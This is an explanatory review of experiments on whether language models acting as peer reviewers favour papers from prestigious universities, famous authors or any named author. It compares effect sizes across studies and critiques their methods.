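Most language models tested score a paper slightly higher when its author works at a top university. In experiments that use real university names, the average gap appears to be at most about 2% of the rating scale, and often below 1%. That is too little to matter for most papers, but it can decide a borderline one. Two experiments reported no bias, although their numbers are close to those of the experiments that found bias.

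### Ten papers from one journal

Howell and colleagues took their ten articles from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal. Besides Harvard and Bridgewater State, they compared Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. GPT-4o-mini performed five tasks for each version of a paper. As an editor, it scored the manuscript from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As a specialist reviewer, with recent abstracts from the same field in the prompt, it gave a second score, wrote comments and decided whether to recommend rejection. The experiment produced 402,500 responses, including 2,500 from the blinded condition.

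| GPT-4o-mini's verdict | No author shown | Less famous university | Harvard or Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score as editor | 81.4 | 81.7 | 82.5 |
| Average score as reviewer | 71.8 | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| Recommends rejection as reviewer | 8.2% | 6.9% | 6.4% |

Howell and colleagues estimate that a less famous university lowered the editor's score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised the rate of rejection recommendations by half a percentage point. They describe this as a rise from 6.7%, the average for all submissions, to 7.2%.

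The evidence for lower scores is much stronger than the evidence for more rejections. The penalty on the editor's score appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and it remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The effect on rejections had a p-value of 0.045, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05. The estimated increase was 1.6 percentage points in biology and close to zero in the other two fields. The sample contained only three biology papers, so a single paper near the model's rejection threshold could account for the whole effect.

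The first version of the study, from September 2025, stressed the risk of rejection and called the differences in quality scores modest. The 2026 revision relies on the quality scores instead and treats most of the rejection results as fragile.

As editor, the model rejected 10% of the submissions without review. The rejected submissions were all in biology, and the rate was nearly the same for every university. The model probably rejected one of the ten papers almost every time and the other nine almost never, so no paper was borderline enough for the university to change the decision.

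Papers with no author did worst. There were only 500 blinded runs for each task, so this could be chance. But a tester who compared Bridgewater State only with blinded papers might have concluded that an obscure affiliation helps.

One result on rejections did remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Moving from a famous university to a less famous one raised the rejection rate by 1.6 percentage points more for women than for men. Averaged over all four universities, the author's gender made almost no difference to rejections, so a test that varied only gender would have missed this difference.

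### Nine models and sixteen institutions

In a broader experiment, *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) found the same preference in all nine models it tested. It used 252 papers submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR had rejected half of them, so the sample included weaker work than the *PNAS* articles. Each prompt contained a full paper with one author and one affiliation, and instructions to write a critical review with a rating from 1 to 10.

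The researchers chose eight highly ranked institutions, including MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua, and eight lower-ranked ones, including Savannah State University in the US and the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. Each institution appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Each paper therefore had 16 versions from highly ranked institutions and 16 from lower-ranked ones, which makes 256 pairs with one version from each group. For each model, the researchers counted how often the version from the highly ranked institution received the higher rating, how often the other version did, and how often the two tied. The table shows the results for papers that ICLR accepted.

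| Model | Hard rating: strong wins | Hard rating: weak wins | Soft rating: strong wins | Soft rating: weak wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 68.6% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6% | 9.5% | 52.8% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 2.0% | 52.1% | 35.4% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% | 5.5% | 65.3% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8% | 9.4% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
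| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 49.8% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 56.8% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | not reported | not reported |

All nine models showed a statistically significant preference for strong institutions over weak ones. The results for rejected papers were similar. Averaged over the models, the preference appeared in all 21 subfields of the conference, though only three models showed it in neuroscience and cognitive science.

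Most comparisons of hard ratings were ties. Llama 3.1 70B gave both versions of an accepted paper the same hard rating 97% of the time.

### What soft ratings add

To find shifts too small to change a hard rating, Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated soft ratings. The model first writes its comments on the paper. The researchers then hold those comments fixed and use the probability the model assigns to each possible rating r from 1 to 10:

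soft rating = Σ r × P(r | paper, byline, comments)

They round the result to two decimal places, so ties are rare. With Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, strong institutions won 4.3% of comparisons and lost 1.5% on hard ratings. On soft ratings, they won 68.6% and lost 26.6%.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make models behave well may have hidden a bias without removing it. But any model, however it was trained, would show the same contrast if its probabilities shifted too little to change the most likely rating. Testing their explanation would require comparing a model's ratings before and after that training.

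A win rate also shows the direction of an effect but not its size. If a strong affiliation added 0.01 points to every paper's soft rating, it would win 100% of comparisons. If it instead added a full point to one paper in ten and nothing to the rest, it would win only 10%, but the average effect would be ten times as large. Ministral's 68.6% win rate therefore doesn't mean that its bias is large.

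The hard ratings are whole numbers, so they allow a rough estimate of the gap in points. If every win is by exactly one point, the average gap equals the strong institutions' win rate minus the weak institutions' win rate. For accepted papers, that gives 0.03 points for Ministral 8B, 0.09 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.18 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the largest of the nine models' gaps. The estimate for GPT-4o-mini is about 1% of the ten-point scale. Howell and colleagues found a gap of 0.8 points out of 100 when the same model scored papers as an editor, with different papers and different universities.

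### When the affiliation changes the decision

To measure the effect on decisions, Macharla Vasu and colleagues took each model's ratings of papers without author information and set a cutoff that matched ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7%. They then added an affiliation and counted how many decisions changed.

QwQ 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised 21.4% of rejected papers to acceptance under a strong affiliation and 17.5% under a weak one. The effect of prestige is the difference, 3.9 percentage points. Most of the changes therefore had nothing to do with prestige, and may come from the presence of any author at all or from chance variation in the ratings. Among accepted papers, the model lowered 3.2% to rejection under a strong affiliation and 7.9% under a weak one, a difference of 4.7 points.

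These percentages match whole numbers of papers out of 126, the size of each half of the sample. If the researchers calculated them that way, the differences are five papers and six papers. Differences that small are weak evidence for one model, but the researchers also report decisions for three others, which all changed in the same direction. The gap was widest for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, where 16.7% of rejected papers rose under strong affiliations and 10.3% under weak ones.

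The effect of adding an affiliation varied between models. Even a weak affiliation produced a net increase in acceptances with QwQ 32B, while even a strong one produced a net decrease with the two DeepSeek models. Comparing against a blinded baseline can therefore overstate or understate the effect of prestige, so comparing strong and weak affiliations is safer.

### Publication record, career stage and journal

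An author's stated publication record affected ratings more than the institution did. Macharla Vasu and colleagues described the same author as having either 100 publications in top venues or none. For accepted papers from strong institutions, GPT-4o-mini gave the author with 100 publications a higher rating in 42.9% of cases and never gave a lower one. For weak institutions, the figure was 52.4%, again with no lower ratings. If each higher rating was one point higher, the publication record raised ratings by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on average, around five times as much as a strong affiliation did.

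Career stage mattered in most models too. When the researchers described the author as either a senior head of a research group or an undergraduate, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite favoured the senior author in 41.3% of accepted papers from strong institutions and the undergraduate in 4.8%. Llama 3.1 70B favoured each author in 1.6%. Judging by the percentages, each comparison probably rests on about 63 papers, so differences of a few points mean little.

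The replication studies are more compatible with giving weight to an author's record than to a university's name. But papers rarely state how many top publications their authors have, so an author's record would ordinarily affect a model's score only if the model recognised the author or looked them up.

The journal may matter more than the university, at least when a model judges people rather than papers. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models to score candidates for scholarships, jobs, loans, research grants and policy projects from 0 to 10. Candidates who had published in *Nature* scored 1.94 points higher than those who had published in a little-known open-access journal. Coming from MIT rather than the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador added only 0.34 points. However, the two journals are at opposite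 extremes of prestige, and they also differ in subject, since the little-known one specialises in a niche branch of logic. Publishing in *Nature* is also the candidate's own achievement, so rewarding it is not bias in the same sense as favouring an affiliation.

### Two experiments that reported no bias

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, Shen, Wang and colleagues tested five open models on 200 organ transplantation papers. The models guessed which quarter of the field's journal ranking each paper came from, rather than scoring it. They saw each paper with no affiliation, with a prestigious one and with a less prestigious one. The researchers took the affiliations from a citation ranking that put the US National Institutes of Health first and the Walter Reed Army Institute last.

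None of the models showed a statistically significant association between a paper's affiliation and the model's guess. Gemma 2 (p = 0.08) and Qwen 2.5 (p = 0.054) came close, but the answers behind those results did not fit a preference for prestige. When they saw no affiliation, Gemma 2 put more papers in the bottom quarter and Qwen 2.5 put more in the top quarter.

This is weak evidence that the models were impartial. They guessed the exact quarter at most 35% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and their answers clustered in the middle two quarters. The statistical test ignored the order of the quarters and treated three readings of the same 200 papers as separate samples. Both choices make a small, consistent preference harder to detect.

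All five models placed more papers in the top half of the ranking under the prestigious affiliation than under the less prestigious one. Across the five models, the shares were 53.6% and 51.5%, compared with 49.7% when the models saw no affiliation. A gap of two percentage points could easily be chance. Shen and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by von Wedel and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 judged 30 abstracts under 30 affiliations. Its acceptance rates differed by 1.7% between higher-ranked and lower-ranked institutions.

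*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports the more informative null result. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed each version of 165 papers three times. The papers were submitted to ICLR 2026, after both models' training data ended, so neither model could have seen them in training. They included 50 clear accepts, 50 borderline papers and 50 clear rejects.

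| Average score out of 10 | Prestigious affiliation | No author shown | Low-prestige affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.44 | 7.43 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.13 | 7.11 | 7.08 |

Alharbi concludes that identity did not influence the scores, although both models scored the three conditions in the order a bias towards prestige would produce. The gaps between the prestigious and low-prestige versions were 0.8% and 0.7% of the score. Howell and colleagues found gaps of 1.0% and 0.6% and called them bias. The two studies differ mainly on whether gaps this small count as an effect. Howell's team had 80,000 responses for each task, enough to measure small gaps precisely. Alharbi had about a thousand reviews per model in each condition and gives no margin of error for the scores, so the gaps in that study may be chance.

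### Planted errors

Alharbi also tested whether a prestigious affiliation makes a model check a paper less carefully. He planted 145 errors in 55 of the manuscripts. For example, one error changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place, while the results section still gave the original figure. A careful reader could find every error by comparing parts of the paper.

With an ordinary review prompt, the models found 12.1% of the errors (22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check). The odds of finding an error were 1.09 times as high with a prestigious affiliation as with no author, and 1.04 times as high with a low-prestige one. Either difference could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published p-value puts the true ratio for prestigious affiliations between about 0.96 and 1.24, so these models are unlikely to have missed many more errors because of a prestigious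 affiliation.

The orthopaedics trial gave a similar result for human reviewers. In both experiments the reviewers missed most of the errors, so neither experiment rules out that prestige would affect a more thorough reviewer, or make reviewers more lenient towards the errors they find.

### Why the scores barely moved

Score compression could explain much of Alharbi's null result. Human reviewers gave the clear rejects an average of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. When the two models read the same papers without figures or authors' names, their averages for every group fell between 7.0 and 7.2. If the models score clear rejects and clear accepts within about 0.2 points of each other, a change of affiliation is unlikely to move the score by more.

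By this standard, the gaps of 0.05 and 0.06 points between affiliations are not negligible, because they are at least a quarter as large as the gap between the best and worst groups of papers. The models' scores varied little with either the source or the evidence.

Compressed ratings can also hide a preference that a finer measure would reveal. Llama 3.1 70B almost always gave both versions of a paper the same hard rating, but its soft ratings favoured strong institutions about twice as often as weak ones. Alharbi recorded only hard ratings, so Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large could also have a preference that those ratings don't show.

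The low-prestige versions may also have lost so little because their affiliations were made up. Alharbi used real prestigious institutions but invented the low-prestige ones, giving them names that sounded like small institutions. A model has learned nothing about a university that doesn't exist, so it may treat the name as unfamiliar rather than as a sign of low standing. But this can't explain why the prestigious institutions gained only 0.01 and 0.02 points over the blinded condition.

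Models can also penalise a paper from an unnamed institution if the prompt describes that institution as obscure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, found that identical papers gained 0.25 points when the prompt attributed them to a "world-leading lab" and lost 0.72 when it attributed them to a "lesser-known institution". These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary affiliation, because a real byline seldom describes the institution's standing so explicitly.

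It is also possible that these two models have no preference at all. The estimated gap in hard ratings for accepted papers clearly differed between models, from less than 0.01 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.18 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. But a very small preference is at least as plausible as none, given the order of the scores in both of Alharbi's models and their similarity to the results for GPT-4o-mini. Testing the two models with soft ratings and real universities of low standing would help to settle the question.

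The models in these paper-scoring experiments are also old, mostly from 2024 or early 2025, and many are small. Newer models might be less biased, or they might spread their scores over a wider range, which would make a bias easier to see.

### Prestige or country?

A famous university and an obscure one often differ in more than prestige. Four of the eight weak institutions that Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose were in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, and none of the strong ones were. The researchers also matched authors' names to countries, so one version of a paper might come from Liam Smith at MIT and another from Tatenda Moyo at Midlands State University in Zimbabwe. If the first version scores higher, the model may be responding to the university, the country or the name.

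Comparing universities within one country removes much of this ambiguity. GPT-4o-mini rated 51 papers higher under MIT than under Savannah State, which is also in the US, and 13 lower. When it compared MIT with Midlands State in Zimbabwe, the figures were 56 and 10. With QwQ 32B, the gap between MIT and Savannah State was wider than the gap between MIT and Midlands State. For these models, the university seems to matter more than the country.

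Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of ranking. Savannah State had the lowest win rate of all sixteen institutions, including those in Africa, in five of the nine models. It is a historically Black university, so a racial association may have lowered its win rate further.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache tried to separate the effect of prestige from that of country, again by scoring candidates rather than papers. In their first experiment, candidates from MIT scored 0.30 points higher than those from Guayaquil, but the two universities differ in both prestige and country. Their second experiment used four universities, one for each combination of prestige and location.

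| Average score out of 10 | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| High prestige | MIT: 7.758 | UNAM, Mexico: 7.525 |
| Low prestige | Framingham State: 7.467 | Guayaquil, Ecuador: 7.447 |

The effect of prestige, the top row's average minus the bottom row's, is 0.185 points. The effect of country, the left column's average minus the right column's, is 0.126 points. Both effects are statistically significant, and Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that prestige matters 1.5 times as much as country.

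The data don't establish that ranking. When we subtract the country effect from the prestige effect, MIT and Guayaquil cancel out:

prestige effect − country effect = UNAM − Framingham State

This difference is 0.058 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.072 to 0.186. Prestige may therefore matter more than country, about the same, or slightly less. The experiment does show that country can't be the whole explanation, because the effect of prestige is clearly above zero.

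The country effect may partly be a prestige effect. MIT scored 0.23 points higher than UNAM, the other high-prestige university, while the low-prestige American university scored only 0.02 points higher than its counterpart. But MIT is more prestigious than UNAM, which Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache place at roughly 100th to 200th in a world ranking. Because they tested only one university for each combination of country and prestige level, they cannot tell whether the models favoured the US or just MIT.

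Models can also favour people from poorer countries. AlDahoul and colleagues had five models play a professor who could share a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the person from the Global South, a group of mostly poorer countries. Two small open models, from Google and Meta, tended to choose the person from the Global North. The larger models' preference depended mostly on national income and was weak or absent when both countries were equally rich.

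The task was to share something scarce, not to judge research, so the same models may not give higher scores to papers from poor countries. But if a model did, a test that compared MIT with the University of Gondar could miss a bias towards prestigious universities, because Gondar might gain as much for its country as it lost for its lower prestige. If a model favoured rich countries instead, the same test would exaggerate the effect of prestige. Pairing universities in the same state, as Howell and colleagues did, avoids both problems.

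## Do models score a paper higher when a famous or senior researcher signs it?

Most models do, and a famous author seems to raise the score more than a famous university does. In the experiments with the clearest numbers, the score gap between high and low standing was mostly 2% to 8% of the rating scale. Two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and gpt-5.6-sol, showed no clear preference for famous authors. In some experiments, part of the apparent benefit of fame could come from showing the model any name at all.

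### Famous economists

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes, 2025) describes an early experiment in which GPT-4o-mini evaluated 30 economics papers. Nine came from leading journals, nine from mid-ranking journals and nine from unranked journals. Another OpenAI model wrote the other three in the style of a leading journal. The researchers credited each paper separately to ten top-ranked economists, ten economists much lower in the same ranking and ten randomly generated names. They paired each name with each of nine universities and also with no affiliation. With one anonymous version of each paper, this made 9,030 versions. The model evaluated each version three times, for a total of 27,090 evaluations.

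Papers scored about 2–3% higher than their anonymous versions when the author was prominent, male or at an elite institution. The researchers call this difference modest but note that it could decide marginal cases at journals with few slots.

The anonymous baseline contained only 90 evaluations, against 27,000 for the named versions, so a few odd scores could have shifted every comparison. The model also answered ten questions about each paper, including its likely citations and the author's chances of getting a grant or tenure. A famous economist's paper will probably attract more citations, so a higher citation forecast doesn't show that the model judged the paper to be better.

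In a later, larger version of the study under the same main title, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four models more directly whether they would recommend a paper to one of the top five economics journals, on a scale from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). They used 330 papers, three from each of 110 journals, and varied the author's name and the university separately. Each model rated each of the 8,910 resulting versions once. The table shows how much each cue changed the rating compared with the anonymous version of the same paper.

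| Cue shown to the model | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Famous female economist | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Random male name | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Random female name | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Harvard | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.18 |

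The random names control for the effect of adding any author. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that these names made no detectable difference, but their estimates for GPT-4o-mini show a small, statistically significant effect. About a quarter of the 0.39 points that a famous man's name added in this model therefore seems to come from having a name at all. A random name barely raised scores in Gemma and Llama, so nearly all of their increase comes from fame. In the three models that scored famous names higher, famous men's names added 0.20 to 0.39 points more than random men's names, or 4–8% of the distance between the lowest and highest scores.

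Llama's preference for famous names may be stronger than measured. Its average rating for anonymous papers in the study's main sample was already 5.72 out of 6, so a famous name could add only about 0.3 points.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is the exception, although it did favour MIT and scored papers from Chulalongkorn University in Thailand 0.15 points lower than anonymous ones. It is a small model and may not have linked the economists' names to their standing. Asking it who they are would test this.

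The three models that favoured fame raised scores by 0.05 to 0.10 points less for the famous women than for the famous men. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe this as a penalty for women. But these models scored papers no lower under random women's names than under random men's, so the gap may instead reflect the choice of economists. If the five men are better known than the five women, a model that responds only to fame would produce the same gap.

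The January experiment included real but lesser-known economists, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini rated prominent economists significantly higher than the lesser-known ones. The larger version dropped this group, so its results can't show whether the other three models favour the most famous economists or any economist they recognise.

### Fame compared with quality

A journal's rank is a rough measure of its papers' quality, so the same experiment can compare how much a model's ratings depend on the author's name with how much they depend on the paper itself. When not told where the papers had appeared, GPT-4o-mini rated those from the top 25 journals 0.30 points higher than those from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Adding a famous man's name raised its ratings by more than 0.30 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated papers from the top 25 journals 0.61 points higher than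 papers from journals ranked 76th to 100th, while a famous name made almost no difference to its ratings.

Journal rank is a poor guide to the quality of any single paper, and every paper from a ranked journal had already passed review, so the models might respond more strongly to quality if it varied more. In a finance experiment by Huber and colleagues, human reviewers were far kinder to a laureate's paper, but that paper was an unpublished draft that might still have needed substantial revision, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

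A model's score can also reflect more than the authors' standing. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) studied finance papers that a conference committee had already selected. Papers that a model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of the field's top three journals within two years. This held after accounting for the authors' school, earlier publications in those journals and editorial experience. But a model that can recognise good papers may still score a paper higher when a famous author's name is on it, as GPT-4o-mini and Gemma did.

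### Recent models and stated reputations

The best evidence on recent models comes from *Who Pays for Open Review?*, in which Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. They sampled 600 submissions to ICLR 2026, covering the whole range of human ratings. Each model rated every paper once with no author and once with each of three author descriptions. The low-reputation author was "a less established researcher with limited prior publications", the middle one was in mid-career with a moderate record, and the high-reputation one was a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations.

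Four of the five models gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author description changed from low to high prestige. The increase was 0.5 points for claude-opus-5, on the conference's scale from 0 to 10, and only gpt-5.6-sol showed no increase. Both versions describe an author, so the presence of author information alone cannot explain the difference.

An average change of 0.5 points can hide large changes to individual papers. The scale allows only even numbers, so the smallest possible change is two points. If every change was a single step, the papers claude-opus-5 moved up outnumbered those it moved down by about a quarter of the sample. One step can turn a 4 (borderline rejection) into a 6 (weak acceptance). Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of the models' verdicts switched between rejection and acceptance.

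The size of the average effect is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues report two different figures for what appears to be the same test. By default, the models read the abstract and introduction with a prompt that described both the conference and the reviewer's role. The researchers then varied how much of the paper the models saw and, separately, the prompt, so the default setting is part of both comparisons.

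| What the models received | Average gap between high and low reputation |
|---|---|
| Abstract only, default prompt | 0.39 |
| **Abstract and introduction, default prompt** | **0.32** |
| Full main text, default prompt | 0.32 |
| Abstract and introduction, prompt about the conference | 0.21 |
| Abstract and introduction, prompt about the reviewer | 0.21 |
| **Abstract and introduction, default prompt** | **0.18** |

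The two rows in bold should match, and the paper does not explain why they differ. The results for individual models fit 0.32 better than 0.18. If ratings rose by 0.2 points for one model, 0.5 for claude-opus-5, 0.6 for another and between 0.2 and 0.6 for a fourth, while gpt-5.6-sol's stayed the same, the average would be between 0.30 and 0.38. For the average to be 0.18, gpt-5.6-sol would have had to rate papers by high-reputation authors at least 0.6 points lower than papers by low-reputation ones. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the average gap is best read as between 2% and 3% of the scale.

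Giving the models the full text did not remove the effect. If they used reputation only as a substitute for content they couldn't see, the score gap should shrink as they read more. The gap shrank slightly when they received the introduction as well as the abstract, but no further when they received the whole main text. They could still be using reputation to judge how likely a paper is to have hidden errors.

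The gap is also large compared with how much the models' scores varied with quality. The models gave between 4.3 and 5.6 to submissions that human reviewers rated 2.7 on average, and between 5.7 and 6.5 to those that humans rated 6.4. Their scores for weak and strong papers therefore differed by at most 2.2 points, compared with 3.7 for the human reviewers. The half point that claude-opus-5 added for reputation is more than a fifth of that 2.2-point difference.

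The descriptions stated reputation more bluntly than a normal byline does. A model might react as strongly to a famous name it recognises, but this experiment didn't use names. The high-reputation description also combined seniority, fame and citations, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Macharla Vasu and colleagues varied career stage and publication record separately and found that either could raise a rating.

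Some of these submissions and their public reviews may have been in the models' training data. Zhao and colleagues argue that this would affect all four versions of a paper equally. An equal effect would not favour any one description, but if a model had memorised a paper's reviews, the description might influence its score less, and the experiment would then underestimate the effect on unfamiliar work.

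### Human ratings at the same conference

Zhao and colleagues also examined more than 18,000 submissions that human reviewers had rated for the same conference. Like AAAI, ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers but allows signed preprints. Some papers were on arXiv before reviewing began, so a reviewer could look up who wrote them. The researchers compared these exposed papers with hidden ones, which had no arXiv preprint until after the decisions. Among papers that received a decision, 5,189 were exposed and 6,700 were hidden.

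The researchers placed each author's institution in one of ten tiers, based on a world university ranking or, for companies, on a language model's judgment of their research standing. Then they estimated how much a paper's average rating rose with each tier.

| Whose institution counts | Increase per tier, authors hidden | Increase per tier, authors exposed | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
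| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.306 |
| Author at the top institution | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.008 |

Ratings rose with author reputation whether or not a preprint revealed the names. When reputation was averaged across all authors, top-tier papers scored about 0.45 points higher than bottom-tier papers with the authors hidden, and about 0.64 points higher when a preprint revealed them. Around 70% of the advantage appeared without a preprint, presumably because authors at leading institutions submitted better papers. The remaining 0.19 points is the estimated effect of visible names. That estimate falls to 0.06 points when reputation is based on the first author alone, and only the all-author result would remain statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons.

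Authors choose whether to post a preprint, so even this difference may not come from the names. Zhao and colleagues found that authors in the exposed group came from more prestigious institutions, with an average university rank of 343 compared with 427. They warn that the human results do not establish a cause, and they treat the estimate as an upper bound.

The exposed group could show a steeper rise in ratings even if no reviewer looked up a name. This would happen if researchers at top universities posted their strongest work early, while researchers elsewhere posted work of any quality. A difference in average prestige alone would not make the rise steeper.

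The estimate could also be too low. Many reviewers of exposed papers probably never searched for the preprint, and some reviewers of hidden papers may have recognised the authors anyway. Both would make the measured difference smaller than the difference between truly open and truly blind review.

Zhao and colleagues had AI models rate the same text under different stated reputations, and they use the results to support their reading of the human data. The experiment shows that a stated reputation can change a model's rating, but not that the human reviewers behaved the same way. The randomised trials on human reviewers are better evidence about that.

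### Why effects concentrate at the borderline

An author's reputation affected human ratings most near the level that decides acceptance. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much reputation changed the chance that a paper's average rating would reach various thresholds. For exposed papers, using the author at the top institution, a one-tier increase raised the chance of averaging at least 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points, compared with only 0.2 points for averaging at least 2 and 0.3 for at least 7.

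This pattern can arise even if reviewers don't rely more on reputation when they are undecided. Suppose a visible name adds exactly 0.1 points to every paper. Only papers that would otherwise have averaged between 4.4 and 4.5 cross a threshold of 4.5, and the same applies at every other threshold. More papers have ratings near the middle of the scale than near the ends, so a uniform bonus changes the most outcomes in the middle. Zhao and colleagues predict this from their mathematical model before they look at the data.

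The hidden group shows a similar peak, at a threshold of about 3.5, although its reviewers had no preprint to consult. Much of the 2.5-point figure must therefore come from real differences between papers. The exposed group's curve lies above the hidden group's and peaks closer to the acceptance threshold, which indicates that names have an effect.

If a model's scores for nearly all papers fall in a narrow range near the acceptance threshold, even a small bonus for fame could change a large share of decisions.

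### Invented CVs and famous names

An author's name may affect a model's judgment differently from a description of their career. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) tested both in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*. They had four models score abstracts from five fields from 1 to 5 on each of ten criteria, such as the clarity of the research question, the support for the conclusions and the grammar.

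For 500 abstracts, the researchers compared a version that gave only the first author's name with versions that added an invented CV, either impressive or weak. A language model wrote the CVs, so they could not have been in the scoring models' training data. For another 1,000 abstracts, the researchers compared a version that gave no author with one that named a famous living researcher in the same field. They used 20 famous names per field and assigned each to ten abstracts at random.

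Sajeva and Merialdo found that weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than impressive CVs or famous names raised them. They also report that larger models were generally more biased, perhaps because larger models learn more about authors and institutions in training.

Both conclusions are uncertain because of how the researchers chose abstracts for the detailed analysis. Many abstracts had received the maximum score before the models saw a CV or a famous name, so their scores could not rise. The researchers therefore looked for increases among the tenth of abstracts with the lowest starting scores, and for decreases among the tenth with the highest.

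Choosing abstracts this way can create an apparent bias where none exists, through regression to the mean. Suppose every abstract deserves a 4, but small changes in the prompt move individual scores up or down by a few tenths, regardless of prestige. The lowest tenth might then start at 3.6 only because the original prompt happened to lower their scores. Under any new prompt they would average about 4, and this increase of 0.4 would look like a reward for fame. The highest tenth would likewise fall, which would look like a penalty for a weak CV.

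Sajeva and Merialdo ran each prompt twice and got identical scores, but this doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the prompt changed.

The researchers could have separated the two explanations by adding an ordinary researcher's name to the abstracts in the fame experiment and an average CV to those in the other experiments. If scores in the lowest tenth rose as much with the ordinary name as with the famous one, fame would not be the cause. They could also use their existing data to compare scores with the impressive and weak CVs across all 500 abstracts, since each abstract received both. This would remove the effect of adding any CV and the need to pick out abstracts with extreme scores.

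Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B showed no significant increase with impressive CVs, although choosing low-scoring abstracts should have raised their scores too. These two models also lowered their scores most for weak CVs. That penalty may be real, at least in part, but its size is hard to trust because a score already near the maximum has far more room to fall than to rise.

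The finding about model size is based on four models from three developers, and it has exceptions. Llama 3 8B, the smallest, showed no significant response to weak CVs, but it responded more to impressive CVs than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The two Llama models were the only pair from the same family, and the larger one did show stronger effects. In the affiliation experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, however, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 hardly differed in their hard ratings. The larger versions of the economics and ICLR studies don't resolve the question either, because they did not compare different sizes of the same model.

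### What an ordinary name does

A name with no prestige can change a model's score. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) used four of his own texts that had never been online, including an essay on Welsh chess and part of a book for the general public. Three recent models scored the quality of the writing from 0 to 10, and only the filename changed. It was either "Document" or "Document from" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model scored each combination of text and filename 152 times, for a total of 10,944 scores.

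Popov reports that files with a human name scored higher than files with no name. The study does not state the size of this effect for each name, but we can work it out from two published comparisons. One compares Chen with the average of Sergey and no name, and the other compares Chen with Sergey alone. Subtracting the second from the first and doubling the result gives the gap between Sergey and no name:

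Sergey − no name = 2 × [(Chen − average of Sergey and no name) − (Chen − Sergey)]

For GPT-6.1 Sol, this is 2 × (0.058 + 0.001), or about 0.12 points.

| Change in score compared with no name | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "from Sergey" | +0.12 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| "from Chen" | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.03 |

Changes of this size are as large as many of the prestige effects measured for universities. Papers with no author also received the lowest scores in the experiment by Howell and colleagues. A researcher who compares a famous name only with no name may therefore mistake the effect of having any name for an effect of fame. The fame experiment by Sajeva and Merialdo is open to this error, but the later economics experiment avoids it by including random names, and the ICLR experiment by comparing two descriptions.

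The effect of a name also varied from text to text, so an average near zero can hide sizeable effects in both directions. On average, Gemini 4 Argon scored files from Chen 0.05 points lower than files from Sergey. But it scored Chen's version of a short answer to an economics exam question 0.24 points higher, and Chen's version of the book extract 0.35 points lower.

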